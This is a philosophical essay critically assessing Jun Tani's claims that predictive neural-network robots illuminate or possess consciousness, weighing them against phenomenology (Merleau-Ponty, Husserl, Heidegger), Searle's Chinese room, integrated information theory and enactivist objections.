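The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* presents his project as a radical new description of embodied experience. He thought philosophers had missed this experience by drifting between empiricism, which builds perception out of sensations, and intellectualism, which builds it out of judgements. His account relies on the body schema, a practical grasp of where one's body is and what it can do. Mooney, in *Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Perception*, considers the schema central to this account because it organises our posture and field of perception around what we are trying to do. A blind man with a cane, for example, feels the kerb at the tip of the cane, not in his palm. The body is also ambiguous between subject and object. When my right hand touches my left, the left is both something I touch and part of me that feels.

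In 1998 Tani described robotics in a similar way, as swinging between the top-down methods of older artificial intelligence and the bottom-up methods of behaviour-based robotics, and he expected to find consciousness between them. But he credited this idea to *The Embodied Mind*, which Varela and his co-authors presented as a continuation of Merleau-Ponty's work. The point Tani cites directly from Merleau-Ponty is that we pay little attention to a healthy body and notice it when we fall ill. He draws the same lesson from the hammer, and he does not mention the body schema.

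Tani gave phenomenology a chapter in his 2016 book, but his experiments hardly depend on Merleau-Ponty. Hand-written programs aimed the wall-following robot's camera and steered its wheels, so the robot didn't learn to use its body. The body matters in that experiment mainly because its slow, inexact movements upset predictions, whereas for Merleau-Ponty it is above all what enables us to perceive and act.

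Tani's 2008 commentary describes an experiment on handling objects that comes closer to a body schema. A humanoid robot learned to link how objects looked to the arm movements for manipulating them. When it saw a new object with a shape between two familiar ones, it produced a movement between those it had learned for them. When researchers guided its arms through a familiar movement, the network generated an image of the matching object. Tani uses the experiment to support Butz and doesn't connect it to Merleau-Ponty.

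In *A Hybrid Human-Neurorobotics Approach to Primary Intersubjectivity via Active Inference*, Chame, Ahmadi and Tani (2020) name Merleau-Ponty among the philosophers who developed the idea of intersubjectivity, which concerns how people understand one another, but they treat the philosophy as beyond their scope. They take the concept they use, primary intersubjectivity, from developmental psychology, where it describes how infants and mothers attune to each other without any theory about other minds.

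Chame and colleagues' demonstration uses a virtual robot that has learned seven closed curves, which together draw a young macaw. A person tries to bring out each curve by moving a computer mouse, and the pen's position is a weighted average in which the person's movement counts for nine tenths. The one session they report lasted a little over three minutes. They were interested in physical contact between partners, but the mouse gave no force feedback, so the person could see what the robot was doing without feeling it. The session may show something about coordination, but it doesn't test an account of the lived body.

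### Awareness when nothing goes wrong

A carpenter who is hammering smoothly can say at once what he is doing if someone asks, without watching his arm to work it out. Husserl held that experience involves an awareness of itself before anyone reflects on it, and Gallagher and the philosopher Dan Zahavi defend this view today. On their account, the carpenter is already aware of the hammering as his own, and this pre-reflective self-awareness doesn't require a breakdown. Tani and White themselves report that Gallagher's minimal self is what remains when we strip away everything unessential to experience. Such a self can't appear and disappear with prediction error. Tani's 2019 paper therefore applies "pre-reflective" to the wrong phase, or at least to only one of the two.

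Heidegger doesn't support Tani here either. He held that skilled use has its own kind of sight, which he called circumspection. The carpenter isn't inspecting the hammer, but he sees the nail, the board and what he has to do next. When the hammer fails, it starts to look different to him, but he was aware all along. Everyday cases also show that error and self-awareness can occur without each other. A pianist may be intensely aware of herself during a flawless performance, and a walker on a rough path may correct her balance without noticing that she had lost it.

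Tani's best reply is to make a weaker claim, most of which is already in Tani and White. They write that the sense of a minimal self is implicit while action goes smoothly, and that it "becomes an object of consciousness" when synchrony breaks down. Prediction error would then help explain when a person attends to herself, but would not have to explain when experience begins. A follower of Husserl could accept this, since reflecting on oneself is a further act that pre-reflective awareness makes possible. The reply also fits Tani's 2008 statement that the self exists in the coherent phase. But Tani and White also call the smooth phase "unconscious", and they would have to mean only that it lacks explicit self-consciousness.

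Even the weaker claim goes beyond what the robots did. When the wall-following robot's errors grew, it directed its attention to the world, looking longer at the landmarks much as the carpenter looks at the loose hammer head. The running measure of how well its predictions matched came closest to representing the robot's own condition, but the program used that measure in both coherent and incoherent phases.

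## Can building a robot test a claim about experience?

Tani thinks his robots can do more than illustrate what philosophers have written about experience. He and White argue that building them is a way of testing it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experience has a structure that phenomenologists can describe. The present, for example, includes the just-past.
2. One can restate such a structure as dynamics, meaning a pattern in how a system's state changes over time.
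3. Nobody can record everything that goes on in a living brain, or run part of someone's life again with one thing changed. With a robot's neural network, researchers can do both.
4. They can therefore build a system in which the pattern should appear, check whether it does, and work out what produces it.

White and Tani conclude that work on robots reaches a level of detail about consciousness that nobody can reach by studying brains alone.

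It is largely true that researchers can record and repeat robot experiments. A network's state is a list of numbers, which a researcher can save and reload. A robot's body and surroundings are harder to reset. Tani and White note that a tutor who guides a robot through a movement never produces exactly the same movement twice. They still prefer physical robots to simulated ones, partly because it is hard to simulate a person guiding a robot by hand, even though this means the experiments they value most can't be repeated exactly.

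An experiment that Yamashita and Tani published in 2008 shows what access to a network is good for. They built a network whose layers run at different speeds. Each unit follows a rule of the form

$$c_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\right) c_t + \frac{1}{\tau}\, I_t$$

where $c_t$ is the unit's internal state at step $t$, $I_t$ is the input it receives from other units, and $\tau$ is its time constant. With $\tau = 2$, the unit moves halfway towards its input at every step. With $\tau = 50$, it moves only 2 per cent of the way, so it changes slowly. After training, the slow layer combined movements that the fast layer produced, as in Tani's 2019 simulation of a humanoid. When Yamashita and Tani gave all the layers the same time constant, the network no longer developed movements that it could recombine. According to Tani and White, later experiments under more complex conditions gave the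 same result.

Nobody could do this to a person, and it is good evidence that reusable movements in such a network depend on the difference in speed. But even a complete recording of the network would show only how its state changes, and any conclusion about experience would need separate support.

### Whose impressions?

Near the end of his 2004 paper on Husserl and time, Tani describes how he gets from a running robot to a theory. He first watches its sensor readings or network activity live and forms impressions that the activity is going smoothly, has got stuck or has suddenly changed. He calls this the "pure dynamics level" and considers it the purest kind of observation because no prior assumptions have shaped it. He then analyses the recorded activity and replaces his impressions with technical terms such as convergence, incoherence and attractor (a pattern a system tends to settle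 into). Finally, he examines these dynamics in light of the cognitive constraints acting on them.

Tani suggests that the intuitions he gets from watching a robot could correspond to experience at the level of Husserl's absolute flow, the consciousness beneath retention and protention. He reads Husserl as saying that this flow is continuous but sometimes stagnates, and that the stagnation starts the process that leads to a conscious perception of time.

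However, the impressions are Tani's own, while the recordings come from the robot, so the two don't describe one subject. In Varela's neurophenomenology, by contrast, the account of an experience and the brain recording can come from the same person. Husserl also thought of the absolute flow as the flow in which all watching takes place, not as something one could watch on a display. Tani's impressions probably also depend on assumptions, since someone who has trained recurrent networks for years will notice things in their activity that a visitor would miss.

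One can still defend the procedure as a way of finding good descriptions. In that role, it partly meets a worry that the roboticist Stéphane Doncieux raised in *Hierarchical Predictive Coding in Autonomous AI and Development*, a 2017 exchange about Tani's book in the CDS Newsletter. Doncieux pointed out that researchers need a result they can publish, so they choose tools that measure what they hope to see. They then find "expected emergence" and discover anything else only by luck. Researchers who watch a robot before deciding what to measure at least have a chance of noticing behaviour they did not expect.

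Tani instead proposed evolving the innate structure of networks over generations in hundreds of interacting robots. This would leave less for the designer to decide, so it would also help address Giovanni Pezzulo and Martin Butz's complaint, in the same exchange, that Tani's networks have a predetermined hierarchy. But researchers would still have to decide what to look for in the evolved robots.

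### "Is anybody home?"

The three-part essay in the American Philosophical Association's newsletter begins with the philosopher Piotr Boltuc asking whether a robot that does everything a conscious being does would have any experience of its own. Boltuc thinks machines could be conscious, but he expects engineers to build a conscious machine only after they find out what generates first-person awareness in brains.

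Boltuc also edited the newsletter, the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers*, and White had worked with Tani's group, so the essay is not an outside assessment of Tani's research. In his 2017 editor's note, Boltuc placed the second part of the essay on the border between science and philosophy, "and on the science side at that". He added that its later sections draw largely on Husserl to reach a broad definition of consciousness.

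White and Tani reject the search for a single generator of consciousness. They think consciousness has no single location and has to be studied in how a whole agent deals with the gap between what it anticipated and what it meets. They also reject the usual tests for machine consciousness, because a machine might pass for a person in conversation, reproduce a brain's activity patterns or report having feelings, and still experience nothing. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own proposal. A robot might have the right dynamics and still experience nothing, unless they can show why dynamics differ from behaviour and activity patterns in this respect.

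White and Tani also respond to Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes out good answers by matching symbols according to the rules, without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. White and Tani reply that Tani's robots don't just match incoming symbols with outgoing ones, because they anticipate their input based on their own past and use the difference between the anticipated and actual input to improve.

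Searle considered robots in his original 1980 paper. He supposed that, without the man's knowledge, some of the symbols came from a camera and others drove motors, and argued that the man would understand no more than before. The man could also run Tani's network. He would multiply sensor readings by weights, compare the result with the next reading, and adjust the weights by rule. He would be doing everything the network does without knowing that he was steering a robot along a wall.

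### Formal consciousness

White and Tani set three conditions for formal consciousness, which depends on a system's dynamics and not on how convincingly it behaves:

- The system repeatedly reconciles its intentions with what it perceives, as it moves between stable and unstable states.
- It develops a "private language", an internal code of its own, which it then generalises into terms it has in common with others.
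- It shares an environment of objects with those others, which gives the common terms their grounding.

They count Tani's robots as examples of formal consciousness, though some fit better than others. The humanoids that imitated people shared movements with a partner. The wall-following robot of the 1990s, on which Tani bases his claim about self-consciousness, was alone in its workspace and had nobody to develop common terms with.

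The private language is also hard to reconcile with the argument for building robots. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who made the phrase famous, meant a language that only its speaker could understand, and he argued that no such language could exist. If researchers can record all of a network's internal code, the code can't be private in that sense. It is private only because it is peculiar to one network, as a form of shorthand might be peculiar to one person. But consciousness seemed hard to study because other people have no direct access to it, and the condition no longer captures that difficulty.

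White and Tani distinguish two grades of consciousness. "Most-consciousness" appears when, for example, someone making coffee on autopilot spills the milk. "Myth-consciousness" is the ability to take one's whole self as an object, as a novelist does with a character. They hold that Tani's robots formalise most-consciousness and have the potential for myth-consciousness.

The main theory of consciousness that White and Tani argue against is neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. It identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts affect one another as an irreducible whole. On this theory, a system can be conscious without any contact with the outside world, and even a photodiode that distinguishes light from dark has one bit of consciousness. White and Tani object that consciousness appears when integration breaks down and the system has to restore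 it.

By integration, Tononi means causal connections inside a system, while White and Tani mean the fit between an agent's predictions and its surroundings. When the wall-following robot met an unexpected corner, the fit failed, but the units in its network were as closely connected as before. The robot's failures therefore don't count against Tononi's theory. The theory does present a difficulty for Tani. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have argued that a conventional digital computer would have hardly any consciousness even if it simulated a whole brain, because consciousness depends on how the hardware is connected. If they are right, the dynamics of a network running on such a computer can't make it conscious.

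In the 2017 exchange, Tani wrote that robots built on these principles "could have subjective experiences, just like us". Three roboticists, Douglas Blank, James Marshall and Lisa Meeden, agreed in CDS Newsletter that robots could one day be conscious, if they also had curiosity and kept learning throughout their lives. The philosopher Andy Clark praised Tani's work but suggested a more demanding condition, that distinctively human experience may emerge only when we ourselves appear in the long-term models we use to predict and control our future actions. A sudden prediction error, however large, does not meet this condition.

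### What would count against the claim?

Husserl's descriptions are hard to refute with a robot. If a network with no trace of earlier notes predicted melodies perfectly, it would show that prediction doesn't require such a trace, but people would still hear "Mi" as coming after "Do". A robot can, however, refute a claim about mechanism. For example, if a network with enough capacity divided an unvarying sequence of movements into segments, that would count against Tani's explanation of segmentation.

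Linking a mechanism to experience requires reports from people. Tani and White come closest to this when they discuss the cutaneous rabbit illusion. A person receives three taps on the forearm, less than 0.3 seconds apart. The first two land on the same spot and the third lands further along, but the person feels the second tap closer to the third than it was. The later tap has apparently changed how the person experiences the earlier one.

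Tani's networks could explain this, because they revise their interpretation of the recent past to reduce the latest error. A network that predicted the third tap on the same spot would reduce the error by moving the second to the midpoint. Tani and White offer this as a possible explanation but did not simulate it. Its strength is that it can be tested by asking people where they felt the second tap. The evidence about experience would then come from those people rather than from the network, which provides only a possible mechanism.

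Tani's speculation about free will can be checked in the same way. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that brain activity builds up before people are aware of deciding to move. In the CDS Newsletter, Tani suggests that chaos in the higher levels of a network could correspond to this unconscious beginning, and that awareness comes afterwards, through the effort of reducing conflict with the outside world. But Libet's subjects dated their decision to about a fifth of a second before they moved, when the movement had not yet met any resistance. Tani would have to say that they became aware of it later than they reported. Experiments on people could settle this, for instance by testing whether events after a movement change when people think they decided.

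Evidence of this kind bears less on the idea that consciousness arises in breakdown. White and Tani define formal consciousness partly by breakdown and recovery, then find breakdown and recovery in the robots. This shows that the robots satisfy the definition, but not that the definition picks out consciousness, which is what Boltuc and Searle were asking about. At the end of the essay, White and Tani ask what stops us from recognising consciousness in a suitably designed machine as readily as we recognise a chair, and answer that we fail to recognise where it comes from in ourselves. By answering this way, they treat disagreement as a fault in the critic, which makes it hard to say what result would change their minds.

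A study of skilled athletes might help test Tani's account. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper with the philosophers Massimiliano Cappuccio and Michael Kirchhoff on choking in sport, the collapse of a skilled athlete's performance under pressure. A common explanation in psychology is that athletes choke when they start attending to movements they normally make automatically. If so, self-awareness comes first and causes the breakdown, whereas in Tani's reading of Heidegger's hammer the breakdown comes first. If athletes regularly reported watching themselves before their movements went wrong, breakdown could not be what makes self-awareness possible.

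### A robot with nothing to lose

Enactivists, who develop Varela's view that mind grows out of the activity of living things, object to the whole approach. They hold that food and danger matter to an organism because it dies unless it keeps rebuilding itself. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in 2009 that a body and sensors are not enough to make anything matter to a machine. On this view, a robot that mistakes a corner for a coloured object makes an error by the researchers' standards but has nothing at stake.

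White and Tani reply that in formal consciousness the free energy principle "stands in for the material component" of biological consciousness. According to this principle, an organism survives by keeping itself within certain limits, and it does so by minimising a quantity called free energy. Tani and White illustrate it with an imaginary snowflake that has wings and anticipates gusts of wind so that it can stay in freezing air. If it drifts out, it melts. They write free energy as

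$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\ln p(X \mid z)\big]$$

where $X$ is what the senses deliver, $z$ stands for the hidden causes behind it, $p(z)$ is what the system expected of those causes beforehand, and $q(z)$ is its current estimate. The term with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the estimate has moved from the expectation. The other term measures how well the estimate accounts for the sensations. Free energy is therefore low when the system can explain what it senses without changing its mind much. Under some simplifying assumptions, this is the quantity that Tani's networks with parametric biases minimise.

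The reply depends on what $X$ is about, which the equation doesn't specify. The snowflake's predictions are about whether it will go on existing. Tani's humanoid predicts the position of a ball and the angles of its own joints, and it is in no danger if it gets them wrong. Yamabico, a mobile robot that Tani used in the 1990s, is an even clearer case. It explored a workspace until its battery ran out, after about 200 junctions, and its network trained overnight while the battery charged. The network received range images, distances and a record of which way the robot had turned, but no information about the battery, which determined whether the robot could keep going.

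White and Tani could strengthen their reply with a robot that had to predict and control its own charge and damage to keep running. Enactivists might still object that such a robot doesn't produce its own parts. But its errors could shut it down, and researchers could test whether it behaved differently during a breakdown from a robot that didn't face that risk.

Tani and White report that Froese and the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi, in a 2019 paper, allow that an artificial agent might make sense of its world, provided that physical causes leave some indeterminism. Froese and Taguchi look for this indeterminism in quantum mechanics. Tani and White prefer chaos and see no need for quantum effects. Chaos explains why nobody can predict for long what such a robot will do. But a chaotic system can be fully deterministic, with each state fixed by the one before, so chaos doesn't supply the indeterminism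 that Froese and Taguchi say an agent needs.
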